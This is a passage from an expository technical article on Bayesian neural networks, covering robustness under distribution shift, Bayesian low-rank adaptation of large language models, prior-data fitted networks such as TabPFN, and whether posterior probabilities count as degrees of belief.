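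High uncertainty away from the data is also not always desirable. A modeller who knows that a quantity repeats with a fixed period can predict it confidently many periods ahead. In one of D'Angelo and Henning's examples, a periodic prior had about half the test error of the distance-based prior (0.014 compared with 0.029), but its uncertainty no longer indicated where the data were. The posterior variance measures how much the plausible functions differ in their output for a given input, and they may differ little even when the input is unusual.

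Most benchmarks can't fully reveal this problem because they include only a few kinds of unusual image. D'Angelo and Henning suggest instead generating inputs for which the model has low uncertainty and checking whether they resemble the training data.

Unfamiliarity can also be measured directly, without a posterior over the network's weights. *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies* (Keller, Bloße and colleagues, 2026) does this for a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The method applies a distance-based Gaussian process to the model's internal features and uses the process's variance as the score. On simulated household tasks, the score predicted which tasks would fail about as well as disagreement between two separately trained models did, and it was up to 50 times faster to compute. The method relies on features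 that separate unfamiliar situations from familiar ones, which training doesn't guarantee. In their 2026 survey, Gillis and Trappenberg place distance-based methods in the top tier for detecting unfamiliar inputs, although they call deep ensembles the gold standard for uncertainty.

### Accuracy on corrupted images

In the HMC study, Izmailov and colleagues also tested whether the networks could still classify damaged images. They used CIFAR-10-C, which applies 16 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur, to the CIFAR-10 test images at five intensities. The table gives the average accuracy and the drop from accuracy on the clean images.

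| Method | Accuracy, corrupted images | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| HMC, one chain | 70.9% | 18.7 |
| Single trained network | 71.0% | 12.4 |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 77.0% | 11.5 |
| Mean-field inference | 75.4% | 11.1 |
| SGLD | 78.8% | 10.5 |
| Cyclical stochastic-gradient HMC | 76.4% | 13.2 |

HMC had matched or beaten all of these methods on clean images, but it lost the most accuracy on corrupted ones. At high intensities, the average over all 720 HMC samples did worse than one ordinary network. For the strongest pixelation, its accuracy was 44 per cent, compared with 69 per cent for the single network. Its uncertainty estimates did not make up for these errors, since its log-likelihood at the highest intensity was also slightly worse on average. Bayesian methods that need less computation did much better, but Izmailov and colleagues suspect this is because those methods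 approximate the posterior poorly.

### Weights that the training data never use

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) explained much of this failure in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*. Some pixels, such as those in the corners of handwritten-digit images, are black in every training image, so the weights attached to them keep their prior distribution. The MAP estimate sets these weights to zero, where a Gaussian prior has its highest density.

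Suppose a pixel x is 0 in every training image, its weight w has a standard normal prior, and the rest of a test image contributes 2 to the output. The output is then 2 + wx. If dirt changes x to 3, the MAP network still outputs 2, because its w is 0. The outputs of networks drawn from the posterior have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 3. For example, a network with w = −1 outputs −1.

The mean is still correct in this example, as it is whenever the output is linear in the weights, but a ReLU unit shifts it. If the pixel contributes ReLU(wx), negative values of wx become 0 and positive ones stay the same, so the average contribution is 3 × 0.399, or about 1.2. The averaged output is then 3.2, while the MAP network still gives 2. In a deeper network, such shifts pass through later layers and can change the predicted class. Izmailov and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions,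 a bright enough pixel can determine the class a sampled network predicts, regardless of the rest of the image.

The same thing happens with any weighted sum of pixels that is constant across the training images, of which an always-black pixel is a special case. For example, if two neighbouring pixels are always equal, the data don't determine the difference between their weights, and noise that makes the pixels differ makes the prediction depend on that difference. A convolutional network uses the same filter weights all over the image, so a black corner does little harm, but a pattern that holds in every small patch still causes the problem.

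To test the explanation, Izmailov and colleagues added noise to digit images in chosen directions. Along the 50 directions in which the training images vary least, noise made the HMC predictions less accurate but barely affected the MAP network. Along the 50 directions in which they vary most, the two were about equally robust. These results are strong evidence for the explanation. Very small training sets, which leave more directions undetermined, gave a similar result on clean digits. With 50 examples, HMC reached 53 per cent accuracy and the MAP network 66 per cent, but with 1,000 examples both reached about 90 per cent.

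The mechanism also explains why methods that need less computation are more robust than HMC. The members of a deep ensemble are roughly MAP estimates, so their unused weights are small. Mean-field inference underestimates the variance of undetermined combinations of weights, as in the earlier example with two weights, and that error helps on these inputs. On digits with added Gaussian noise, accuracy was 71 per cent for the MAP network, 63 per cent for mean-field inference and 43 per cent for HMC. In ordinary training without weight decay, an unused weight keeps its starting value, and larger starting values made networks less robust to most corruptions.

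The problem seems to come more from the prior than from averaging. Under an independent Gaussian prior, a corner pixel is as likely to matter as one in the middle. Hardly anyone believes this, but someone who did should be unsure about a digit with a bright corner.

### A prior based on the training inputs

Izmailov and colleagues therefore proposed a prior for the first layer, called EmpCov, that gives little variance to directions the training inputs don't use:

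w ~ N(0, αΣ + εI)

Here w contains the weights going into one hidden unit, Σ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, α sets the overall scale and ε is a small positive number. If a pixel is always zero, the prior variance of its weight is ε. With ε = 0.0001, the average shift in the ReLU example falls from 1.2 to 0.012. The prior uses the training inputs but not their labels, so it doesn't count the evidence in the labels twice.

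This clearly improved HMC on corrupted images, for both a fully connected network on digits and a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, and made it competitive with deep ensembles. The gains were largest for noise and images from a different collection. For a convolutional network on digits, accuracy under Gaussian noise rose from 33 to 58 per cent.

Even with the new prior, HMC still did worse than the MAP network on CIFAR-10 images with altered contrast. For the convolutional network on digits, the prior barely helped with brightness or fog. Both corruptions add roughly the same amount c to every pixel, which shifts a filter's output by c times the sum of its weights. A second prior, which favours filters whose weights sum to nearly zero, greatly improved accuracy on both corruptions but did not help with Gaussian noise. Each prior thus corrects for a particular kind of change, which the modeller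 has to anticipate.

EmpCov also assumes that directions with a lot of variation are the ones that matter. Izmailov and colleagues tested it on digits with ten extra pixels that revealed the class during training but not at test time. These pixels varied a lot, so the prior gave their weights a large variance. Accuracy fell from 91 to 87 per cent in the fully connected network and stayed at 64 per cent in the convolutional one.

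In *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, Slavutsky and Blei (2025) let the prior depend on the new input as well as the training inputs. This drops the usual assumption that an input without its output carries no information about the weights. For two classes, their prior contains a factor p(1 − p) for every training input and for the new one, where p is the network's probability for the first class. This is equivalent to adding one imaginary example of each class at every input, which pulls the probabilities towards 0.5. Taken literally, this would make the model underconfident on familiar inputs. For a training input with one real label and two imaginary ones, the best-fitting probability of the real label is 2/3, even if the labels contain no errors.

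Slavutsky and Blei's method was more accurate than three distance-based methods on three corruptions from CIFAR-10-C. However, a tenth of the training images had the corruption being tested, and the comparison included neither HMC nor EmpCov. The method also fits a mean-field Gaussian to the last layer only, so its results don't show how the exact posterior would behave under the new prior.

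## Bayesian predictions from large pretrained models

Slavutsky and Blei put a distribution on the last layer only, and some restriction of this kind is almost unavoidable for a large language model. The smallest version of Meta's Llama 2 has 7 billion weights. A Gaussian over all of them would have more than 2 × 10¹⁹ covariances, and a thousand posterior samples would fill 14 terabytes at two bytes per weight. Most users also adapt a model that somebody else trained, so they can't change how it was trained.

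One approach is to treat a small subset of the weights as uncertain and fix the rest. Another is to train a network to output the predictive distribution directly, without computing a posterior over weights.

### How few weights can be random

A 2021 method by Erik Daxberger and colleagues picks individual weights to treat as uncertain from anywhere in the network, not just the last layer. It favours those with the largest estimated posterior variance and keeps all the correlations among them. Ten thousand weights have about 50 million covariances, which is manageable. The predictions leave out any uncertainty about the other weights.

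In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues proved that a network with enough fixed weights needs only one random bias for each dimension of the output to approximate any continuous predictive distribution. For example, suppose the network has a single output and its random bias z is standard normal. If the desired prediction is Gaussian with mean m(x) and standard deviation s(x), the fixed weights only have to compute m(x) + s(x)z. Sharma and colleagues also compared partly and fully random networks on eight data sets and found no systematic benefit from making every weight random.

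The theorem guarantees that suitable fixed weights exist, but those weights must already encode the right predictive distribution. It doesn't show that training will find them, or that applying Bayes' rule to z alone gives sensible uncertainty. It also covers only one input at a time. Because all inputs share the same z, a draw that puts the output 1.5 standard deviations above the mean at one input does so at every other input too, which is a poor joint prediction if the errors are independent.

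### Laplace-LoRA step by step

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a common way to fine-tune a language model, that is, to train it further on a particular task. It keeps each pretrained weight matrix W₀ fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + BA

For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix W₀ and rank 8, B is 4,096 × 8 and A is 8 × 4,096. Together they have 65,536 weights, compared with 16.8 million in W₀. In *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023), Yang, Robeyns and colleagues applied the Laplace approximation to these adapters in the 7-billion-weight Llama 2, so only the adapters' roughly 6 million weights were uncertain.

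The method begins with ordinary fine-tuning, which gives the centre of the Gaussian approximation to the posterior. The prior on each adapter weight is a Gaussian around zero. Since BA = 0 leaves the pretrained model unchanged, using this prior amounts to assuming that the task needs only a small change to that model.

Yang and colleagues then estimate the curvature with the Kronecker-factored approximation, which uses two smaller matrices for each of A and B. One is 8 × 8, but the other is 4,096 × 4,096, as large as the pretrained matrix, so they store a low-rank version of the larger one. A diagonal approximation saved more memory but didn't consistently improve calibration.

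They then choose the prior variance by maximising the Laplace estimate of the marginal likelihood, which needs no validation set. To predict, they linearise the model around the fine-tuned weights, which gives a Gaussian over the outputs for the possible answers. They draw outputs from this Gaussian, apply softmax to each draw and average the probabilities.

The largest improvement came on the small version of Winogrande, a test of common sense with two possible answers per question and 640 training questions. After 5,000 training steps, or about 31 passes through the data, the fine-tuned model had an accuracy of 67.4 per cent and a log-likelihood of −3.15. Always giving both answers a probability of 0.5 would score −0.69. Laplace-LoRA raised the log-likelihood to −0.60 and cut the calibration error from 0.312 to 0.021, with almost the same accuracy. An ensemble of three adapters had a log-likelihood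 of −2.46 and a calibration error of 0.247.

Temperature scaling, a much simpler method, achieves most of this improvement if some labelled data can be set aside. It divides all the model's outputs by one number, chosen on a validation set, before the softmax. (This temperature is unrelated to the one in a cold posterior.) When Yang and colleagues gave both methods a validation set, Laplace-LoRA had the better log-likelihood on all six tasks, but only by 0.01 to 0.05. Laplace-LoRA reduced overconfidence on unfamiliar questions but did not remove it. For a model fine-tuned on elementary science questions, it lowered the calibration error on law questions from 0.352 to 0.247.

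### Newer adapter methods

Later methods mostly simplify the distribution or learn it during fine-tuning. *BLoB* (2024) applies Bayes by Backprop to the entries of A and keeps B fixed at prediction time. *Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models* (2024) takes a trained adapter and searches for the most Gaussian noise that can be added without noticeably hurting its performance on a chosen data set. This is convenient, but the resulting spread is hard to interpret as a posterior because it depends on how much noise can be added before performance drops.

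ScalaBL (2025) places a vector of r random numbers between B and A, where r is the rank, so a rank of 8 needs only eight variances per matrix. *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) replaces these numbers with random switches. The product BA is a sum of r rank-one matrices, and each switch turns one of them on or off with a learned probability. The prediction is an average over ten draws of the switches.

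Lin, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian-LoRA*, use a more flexible distribution. They generate A and B from small random matrices, and a learned transformation can make the distribution of these matrices non-Gaussian. This adds 0.42 million trainable parameters and about 23 per cent to the training time. The table gives their comparison on small Winogrande and on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions.

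| Method | Winogrande, calibration error | Winogrande, log-likelihood | OpenBookQA, calibration error | OpenBookQA, log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 0.308 | −2.75 | 0.098 | −0.71 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.128 | −0.68 | 0.072 | −0.67 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 0.078 | −0.66 | 0.035 | −0.62 |
| BLoB | 0.094 | −0.63 | 0.038 | −0.50 |
| Bayesian-LoRA | 0.049 | −0.79 | 0.057 | −0.49 |

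Lin and colleagues report a reduction in calibration error of up to 84 per cent, from 0.308 to 0.049 on Winogrande. But on the same task their log-likelihood is worse than that of a coin toss. They also trained with label smoothing, which softens the correct labels and so directly discourages confidence. Their ordinary LoRA and Laplace-LoRA baselines were probably trained without it, since the calibration figures for both are identical to those Yang and colleagues published in 2023.

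The results on larger models are more encouraging. On mathematics problems, the log-likelihood of a Qwen3 model with 30 billion weights improved from −1.096 with ordinary fine-tuning to −0.904 with Laplace-LoRA and −0.721 with Bayesian-LoRA, at nearly the same accuracy.

Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, argue that the usual tests reveal little about these methods, because the pretrained model can often answer the questions correctly before fine-tuning. On one standard set of science questions, fine-tuning raised accuracy only from 91.2 to 91.8 per cent. Temperature scaling was competitive with the Bayesian methods on such tasks. On Winogrande, the Bayesian methods helped when the training set was small, but the results of all the methods converged as it grew, as one would expect if the posterior narrows with more data.

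The Bayesian methods had a clearer advantage in active learning, where the models had to identify the equation behind a plotted curve, starting with ten labelled examples and choosing ten more in each round. Every Bayesian method except Laplace-LoRA had a better log-likelihood than the single adapters. Temperature scaling can't supply the mutual information used to choose the examples, because that depends on how predictions differ between networks, and temperature scaling uses only one. ScalaBL did especially well, though Samplawski and colleagues include its developers. Most of the Bayesian methods had to run the whole language model ten times for each prediction.

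Low-rank distributions can also help when there is no single large model to adapt. Toure, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Bayesian Foundation Models*, trained 17 small networks on different kinds of time series. For each new series, they selected the networks whose uncertainty rose least from its level on their own training data. Their 90 per cent prediction intervals contained 89.0 per cent of outcomes, compared with 82.3 per cent when they selected networks by the statistical similarity of the data. The collection needs 64 per cent less storage than ordinary networks because of the low rank, even though using a distribution doubles the number of stored values.

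### Sampling part of Llama 3

Samplers can also work on part of a language model. In *Scalable Bayesian Learning with posteriors*, Duffield, Donatella and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the last attention layer of Llama 3 on school science textbooks. That layer contains 218 million of the model's 8 billion weights. They ran ten chains of stochastic-gradient HMC in parallel and kept the final weights of each.

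The test used 100 scientific statements, each with its last word removed, in English and in Samoan. The detection score works as it did for images, with the Samoan statements as the unfamiliar inputs, so a score of 0.5 again means chance performance.

| Model | Detection, total uncertainty | Detection, epistemic uncertainty | Loss on English | Loss on Samoan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 before fine-tuning | 0.62 | – | 4.68 | 11.41 |
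| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.80 | – | 4.20 | 9.87 |
| One chain | 0.85 | 0.17 | 4.28 | 9.98 |
| Ten chains | 0.90 | 0.95 | 4.40 | 9.83 |

Averaging ten sampled networks raised the score from 0.80 to 0.90, and switching from total to epistemic uncertainty raised it to 0.95. But the loss on English also rose, from 4.20 to 4.40, so the typical probability of the correct continuation fell from 1.5 to 1.2 per cent. That increase in loss could partly be chance, because the loss varied between runs of ordinary fine-tuning with a standard deviation of 0.14.

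The single chain's score of 0.17 means its epistemic uncertainty was usually higher for English than for Samoan. Duffield and colleagues suspect that the chain stayed near one solution, so its samples were too similar for differences between their predictions to be useful. This suggests that the separate training runs matter more than the sampling noise, but the experiment did not include an ordinary ensemble of ten networks, which would settle the question. Telling English from Samoan is also much easier than recognising an unfamiliar question in English.

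A second experiment used the posterior to preserve what a model had learned from earlier data, which temperature scaling can't do. Duffield and colleagues fine-tuned an adapter for Llama 2 on 20 books, one after another, using the Laplace posterior after each book as the prior for the next. If the earlier books had determined a weight precisely, its prior was narrow, and training penalized changes to it heavily. The loss on earlier books stayed low, whereas ordinary fine-tuning made the model forget them.

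### Prediction without a posterior over weights

A prior-data fitted network takes a whole data set as input and returns a predictive distribution for a new case. Samuel Müller and colleagues introduced the idea in 2021. The training program draws weights w for a separate neural network from a prior, uses that network to generate a data set, and hides one of the outputs. The prior-data fitted network is a transformer, the type of network behind language models, and it predicts the hidden output from the rest of the data set. The program repeats this with millions of simulated data sets and trains the transformer to minimise the log loss.

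This leads to the Bayesian answer because, among simulated runs that match the observed data, each weight setting appears in proportion to its posterior probability. Suppose the program draws from the nine weight settings used earlier and simulates an observation at x = 1. Among the runs where the observation is very close to 0.8, about 59 per cent come from the rising curve and 41 per cent from the flat function, which are their posterior probabilities. In general, given a simulated data set D, the hidden output y follows the predictive distribution p(y | x, D). As in the earlier argument for the exact posterior, predicting a distribution q instead raises the expected log loss by KL( p(y | x, D) ‖ q ), so the loss is lowest when q equals the predictive distribution.

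A flexible enough transformer trained on unlimited simulated data would therefore learn exact Bayesian prediction under the chosen prior. Real transformers only approximate it, and the approximation may be poor for data sets that the prior rarely generates.

The best-known example is TabPFN, which predicts one column of a table from the others. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Bayes-Filtered Transformers via Bayesian Predictive Inference* (Fortini, Petrone and colleagues, 2026) describes it as state of the art for tabular data. TabPFN's prior mixes Bayesian neural networks with random models of cause and effect. The first version, from 2022, handled about 1,000 rows, and the version published in 2025 handled 10,000. TabPFN-2.5, released in November 2025, handles 50,000. TabICL, a similar model from another group, can handle several hundred thousand. The user supplies the table and gets predictions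 without training anything.

### Recovering epistemic uncertainty

TabPFN's output gives the total uncertainty but doesn't separate noise in the data from ignorance of the function that generated the data. This matters when a program uses the output to choose the next experiment, because the program may choose inputs where the uncertainty is merely noise. An ensemble of transformers wouldn't solve the problem, because it would measure uncertainty about the transformer's weights rather than about that function.

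Fortini and colleagues estimate this from how much the predictions move as the data arrive. Let g_k be the predicted probability of an event after k examples. The estimated epistemic variance after n examples is V_n/n, where

V_n = (1/n) Σ k² (g_k − g_{k−1})², with k running from 1 to n

A coin with an unknown probability of heads θ shows why this works. Under a uniform prior, g_k is (heads + 1)/(k + 2), so each toss moves the prediction by (y_k − g_{k−1})/(k + 2), where y_k is 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Multiplying by k roughly cancels the denominator, and V_n approaches θ(1 − θ). The estimated variance is then about θ(1 − θ)/n, which matches the exact posterior variance when n is large. For θ = 0.3 and 100 tosses, the standard deviation is about 0.046.

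The method needs n runs of the transformer but no access to its weights or prior. Fortini and colleagues report that the resulting intervals for TabPFN come close to their stated coverage as the data set grows. With small tables, the estimate can depend noticeably on the order of the rows.

The next example should not, on average, move an exact Bayesian prediction in any particular direction, because the prediction should already include any predictable change. Earlier tests found that TabPFN violates this condition. The theorem of Fortini and colleagues allows some violations, but they checked its weaker conditions only on a small transformer trained on coin tosses.

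### Weight uncertainty in generated text

Researchers disagree about how much a distribution over weights adds when a model writes free text. Zhang and colleagues argue that when a model has been fine-tuned on little data, methods that use only its output miss part of the epistemic uncertainty. Such methods include prompting the model to state its confidence and checking whether repeated answers agree in meaning. Yang and colleagues think there is a good case for Bayesian fine-tuning, but that the case for Bayesian pretraining is unclear because the training sets are huge and large pretrained models are already fairly well calibrated.

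An adapter posterior also captures uncertainty only about what fine-tuning could change. If the fixed weights encode a false date, every adapter sampled from the posterior may produce that date, and the agreement will make it look reliable.

Uncertainty from missing information doesn't always appear as weight uncertainty. Qchohi and Rossi (2026), in *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization*, trained a small transformer to infer an arithmetic rule from examples in its prompt. More examples made the rule clearer, and the measured aleatoric uncertainty fell. The usual formula had therefore classified uncertainty about the rule as randomness, because that uncertainty would have remained even if the network's weights were known.

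Most of the evidence comes from multiple-choice questions or single words. On ordinary text, Lin and colleagues raised the log-likelihood per token (a word or part of one) from −1.75 to −1.66, but standard fine-tuning already had a calibration error of only about 0.015. Good calibration for each token doesn't guarantee good calibration for a whole answer. A model may also spread its probability over several phrasings of the same correct answer, so high entropy doesn't necessarily mean that the model lacks the fact.

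Averaging is also harder for long answers. Suppose one sampled network gives a person's dates as 1900–1980 and another gives 1920–1990. Averaging their predictions with equal weights at each date produces 1900–1990 a quarter of the time, although neither network would give that pair of dates. The predictive integral requires either using one sampled network for the whole answer or reweighting each network after every token by the probability it gave that token.

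## Whether the probabilities are degrees of belief

Suppose a Bayesian neural network gives a patient a probability of 0.68 of being ill. If that number is a degree of belief, a doctor with the same information should be 68 per cent confident that the patient is ill. The argument for this has four premises:

1. Degrees of belief should obey the rules of probability and change by Bayes' rule when evidence arrives.
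2. The prior over weights expresses beliefs that somebody holds about the function.
3. Some weight setting correctly describes the process that produced the data.
4. The computed posterior is close to the exact one.

If all four conditions hold, the predictive probability is the degree of belief this person should have in the outcome. A doctor with different prior beliefs could reasonably reach a different probability.

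### Bets and coherence

The best-known argument that beliefs should obey the rules of probability is the Dutch book argument, which goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti. It assumes that someone who believes a statement to degree 0.75 will pay $75 for a bet that returns $100 if the statement is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives the example of a person who believes A to degree 0.75 and not-A to degree 0.30. This person will pay $105 for the two bets, but exactly one of the bets wins, so the person loses $5 whether or not A is true. Any beliefs that break the rules of probability allow a sure loss of this kind, while beliefs that obey them, which philosophers call coherent, do not, at least for a finite number of bets placed at one time.

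Bets placed at different times support Bayes' rule. Suppose someone gives E a probability of 0.5, and gives A a probability of 0.8 if E is true, but plans to believe A only to degree 0.6 after learning E. A bookmaker sells them three bets at prices they consider fair:

- $100 if A and E are both true, for $40
- $80 if E is false, for $40
- $20 if E is true, for $10

If E is false, they get back $80 of the $90 they paid. If E is true, they collect $20 and sell the bet on A back for $60, now their fair price, so they again lose $10.

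The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* notes that the bookmaker can rely on this scheme only if the person has settled on a plan for updating in advance. People often have no such plan, but a program's code always fixes how it updates. Someone who professes a prior and a likelihood but always predicts with a cold posterior therefore has the kind of plan that loses money, unless they regard the cold posterior as the exact posterior of a different model.

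One objection is that a person can refuse to bet. The usual reply is that the person's beliefs are at fault even if no bet is made, because the person considers each bet fair although together they guarantee a loss. The philosopher James M. Joyce published another argument in 1998 that doesn't involve money. It measures a belief's error as its squared distance from 1 if the statement is true, or from 0 if it is false. Beliefs of 0.75 in A and 0.30 in not-A have a total error of 0.1525 if A is true and 1.0525 if A is false. Beliefs of 0.725 and 0.275, which add up to 1, have total errors of 0.15125 and 1.05125, so they are more accurate in both cases.

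But coherent beliefs can still be very inaccurate. Suppose we have seen 100 ravens, all black. Someone who began with a uniform prior over the share of black ravens now gives a probability of 101/102 that the next one is black. Someone who treats each raven's colour as a separate toss of a fair coin gives 0.5, and someone who was certain that exactly 100 of the world's 200 ravens are black gives 0. No bookmaker can guarantee a profit from any of them. The rules of probability and Bayes' rule determine how to get from a prior to a posterior, but they exclude very few priors.

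Coherence can prevent a forecaster from correcting mistakes. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, Dawid proved that a coherent forecaster who learns each outcome before making the next forecast must be certain of being well calibrated in the long run. Yet for any forecasting rule, there is a sequence of outcomes for which its forecasts are miscalibrated. For example, it could rain on exactly the days when the forecast probability of rain is below 0.5. As Oakes (1985) explains, a forecaster who adjusts later forecasts to correct for past miscalibration gives up coherence.

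Users of neural networks routinely make such adjustments. The long HMC run on CIFAR-10 gave probabilities that were too low, and an engineer could easily correct them by temperature scaling on a validation set. Doing so would probably improve the predictions, but the new probabilities would no longer follow from the prior by Bayes' rule.

### Whether anyone believes the prior

Gelada and Buckman, two machine-learning researchers, argued in a blog post that common priors may be useless as a basis for uncertainty. Neural networks can fit almost any labels, including wrong ones. So for any training set D there is a function f that labels every image correctly, and another function g that fits D perfectly but gets other images wrong. If the labels have no noise, both have a likelihood of 1, and Bayes' rule gives

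p(f | D) / p(g | D) = p(f) / p(g)

Training data do not change the relative probabilities of functions that fit them equally well. If the prior gives such functions equal probability whether or not they generalise, so does the posterior, however large the training set. For example, there are 1,024 ways to label ten unseen images with two classes. Under this prior, all 1,024 remain equally probable even after a million training images, so each unseen image keeps a probability of 0.5 for each class.

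This argument is valid, but it is less clear that actual priors are indifferent. Gelada and Buckman suspect that they are, because a Gaussian prior gives similar density to nearby weights, and training moves the weights only slightly whether the labels are right or wrong. They call this speculation. They also confuse the density at one weight setting with the probability of a function, and the nine-setting example showed that these can be very different.

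Wilson (2020), in *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning*, points out that the architecture gives structure to even a vague prior over weights. Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, tested this in an untrained convolutional network with random weights. The network's outputs for two images of handwritten digits were more strongly correlated if the images showed the same digit. They also distinguish what a model can fit from what its prior makes likely. A Gaussian process trained on CIFAR-10 images with random labels fitted all of them, but classified test images at the level of chance (10.4 per cent). With the true labels, the same model reached 72.8 per cent on the training images and 54.3 per cent on the test images. A model's ability to fit noise is therefore no evidence that its prior makes all labellings equally likely.

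A further result of theirs answers the objection more directly. As they replaced more of the training labels with random ones, the estimated marginal likelihood fell, both for a Gaussian process and for a Bayesian ResNet-20. To see why this matters, let C be the correct labels for some further images and R a set of random labels for the same images. By the product rule,

p(D, C) / p(D, R) = p(C | D) / p(R | D)

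The left side compares marginal likelihoods, and the right side compares predictions for images outside D. An indifferent prior would make both sides equal to 1. A higher marginal likelihood for the correct labels means someone who has seen only D should expect C rather than R.

Wilson and Izmailov's estimates are approximate, and the one for the network measures only a single peak, but the HMC results also suggest that the prior is not indifferent. Under an indifferent prior, the exact posterior would classify about 10 per cent of unseen CIFAR-10 images correctly, whereas HMC classified almost 90 per cent correctly. For this network, it is hard to maintain Gelada and Buckman's suggestion that Bayesian networks might work only because their approximations are far from the true posterior.

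The prior usefully favors some functions over others, but it may not represent anybody's beliefs. Wilson argues that a vague prior over weights is often a reasonable description of what people believe, since they rarely prefer one weight setting to another. But they may not prefer one function to another either, and they can't be indifferent about both. In the nine-setting example, the rising curve had a posterior probability of 0.59 after one observation when the weight settings had equal prior probabilities. It would have been 0.78 if the three functions had equal prior probabilities instead.

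Another problem for this premise is Wenzel and colleagues' finding that a typical draw from a ResNet's prior puts nearly all images in the same few classes. Wilson and Izmailov reply that the prior variance of the weights is simply too large, that a little data corrects the problem, and that one can choose a better variance by cross-validation. This is a good answer for someone who wants accurate predictions, but a variance chosen by cross-validation depends on the data, and a prior is supposed to represent what someone believed before seeing them. Fortuin and colleagues insist that a prior should accurately reflect such beliefs, but they take the shape of theirs from trained networks. Their priors also made the cold posterior effect slightly worse in ResNets.

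The choice of architecture is more likely to reflect a real belief than the prior on the weights is. People who choose a convolutional network think that a cat remains a cat when it moves to the left of the picture, but hardly anyone has an opinion about the variance of the weights in a given layer. The predictions depend on both the architecture and the prior.

### When no weight setting is right

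As the nine-setting network showed, the posterior can become very narrow around a wrong answer if no weight setting is right.

Suppose the true function is x², the inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. We fit a straight line a + bx, with standard normal priors on a and b. The table gives the average prediction at x = 1, where the true value is 1.

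| Examples | Prediction at x = 1 | Error | Epistemic standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.325 | 0.675 | 0.307 |
| 100 | 0.332 | 0.668 | 0.100 |
| 10,000 | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.010 |

The error hardly changes, while the epistemic standard deviation shrinks towards zero. With ten examples, the true value is about two standard deviations from the prediction, and with 10,000 it is 67 standard deviations away. Robert Berk proved a general version of this in 1966. Under certain conditions, the posterior concentrates on the parameter settings closest to the true distribution in KL divergence, even if none of them is close. In this example, the closest setting is the flat line at 1/3.

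As a remedy, Wilson and Izmailov propose using a model that can represent every function one considers possible, with a prior that favours the plausible ones. They would rather fit a polynomial of degree 10,000 than a straight line, even to a short series of airline passenger numbers. Neural networks are flexible enough to represent many functions, since a modest one can approximate x² very closely.

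The likelihood is harder to fix by adding units. Suppose a camera takes 100 readings for the one-weight network, but they come in groups of ten nearly identical frames, so only ten are effectively independent. The model treats all 100 as independent and gives the weight a posterior standard deviation of 0.05, when it should be about 0.16. A larger network would have the same error. The cold posterior effect is also evidence that the prior, the likelihood or both are wrong in common image classifiers.

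Proposals to use Bayesian prediction for safety rely on the same assumption. In 2024 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues used the posterior of an ideal Bayesian predictor to derive limits on the probability that an AI system's action causes harm. These limits require the true hypothesis to have a nonzero prior probability. If the prior excludes it, the predictor could be as confident and wrong as the straight-line model.

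Someone who suspects that the model is wrong assigns some probability to possibilities outside it. The network's output leaves those possibilities out, so its probabilities are not that person's degrees of belief.

### The posterior that was never computed

The last premise often fails too, because Gaussian approximations, short sampling runs and ensembles can all give probabilities quite different from those of the exact posterior. *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?* (2025) avoids this problem by restricting some of the weights to a discrete set of values so that the predictive distribution can be computed exactly, but few practical networks allow this.

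The prior, the likelihood and the data mathematically determine the exact posterior. A perfectly coherent person would therefore already know it, because the rules of probability require certainty about every logical truth. Philosophers call this requirement logical omniscience, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists it as one reason to think the Bayesian rules are too demanding for real people. A person who has run only a rough approximation is uncertain about what their own prior implies, and the standard theory does not allow for this uncertainty.

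### A tool judged by its results

One response, roughly what Gelada and Buckman recommend, is to drop the claim about belief and use the posterior to build a good predictor. On their view, a Bayesian neural network is a function from inputs to distributions, and the prior is one more setting to tune. Nobody then has to believe the prior, and recalibrating the output is no longer a problem.

If we don't treat the probabilities as degrees of belief, every claim about them depends on tests, and tests usually measure averages. Suppose we fit the straight line to a large amount of data from the curve x² and also estimate the noise. The noise estimate includes the gap between the line and the curve, so the estimated standard deviation is 0.58 instead of 0.5. Averaged over all inputs, the 95 per cent prediction intervals then contain almost exactly 95 per cent of the outcomes. At x = 1 they contain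 only about 83 per cent, which the average does not reveal. For inputs unlike any in the test set, there are no test results to rely on, yet part of the appeal of degrees of belief was that they would apply to single, unprecedented cases.

### Generalised Bayes

In 2016 Pier Giovanni Bissiri, Chris Holmes and Stephen Walker proposed a way to keep the updating of beliefs without assuming a correct likelihood. The user chooses a loss ℓ that measures how badly weights w predict an example, and the belief about w after n examples is

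q(w) ∝ p(w) · exp( −η Σ ℓ(w, x_i, y_i) )

η sets how fast the data change the belief. The exponential form follows from requiring that updating on two batches of data in turn give the same result as updating on both at once. If ℓ is the negative log-likelihood and η is 1, the result is the ordinary posterior.

The distribution q now represents beliefs about which weights have the lowest average loss, a question that has an answer even if all the weights are wrong. In the straight-line example, the standard deviation of 0.010 is a good measure of uncertainty about the height of the best line at x = 1, and is misleading only if taken as uncertainty about the curve.

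Jeremias Knoblauch, Jack Jewson and Theodoros Damoulas later went further. They argue that large-scale machine learning routinely violates three assumptions of ordinary Bayesian inference: a well-chosen prior, a correct likelihood and enough computing power. They define the posterior as the distribution q, within a family that the user picks, that minimises

E_q[ Σ ℓ(w, x_i, y_i) ] + D(q ‖ p)

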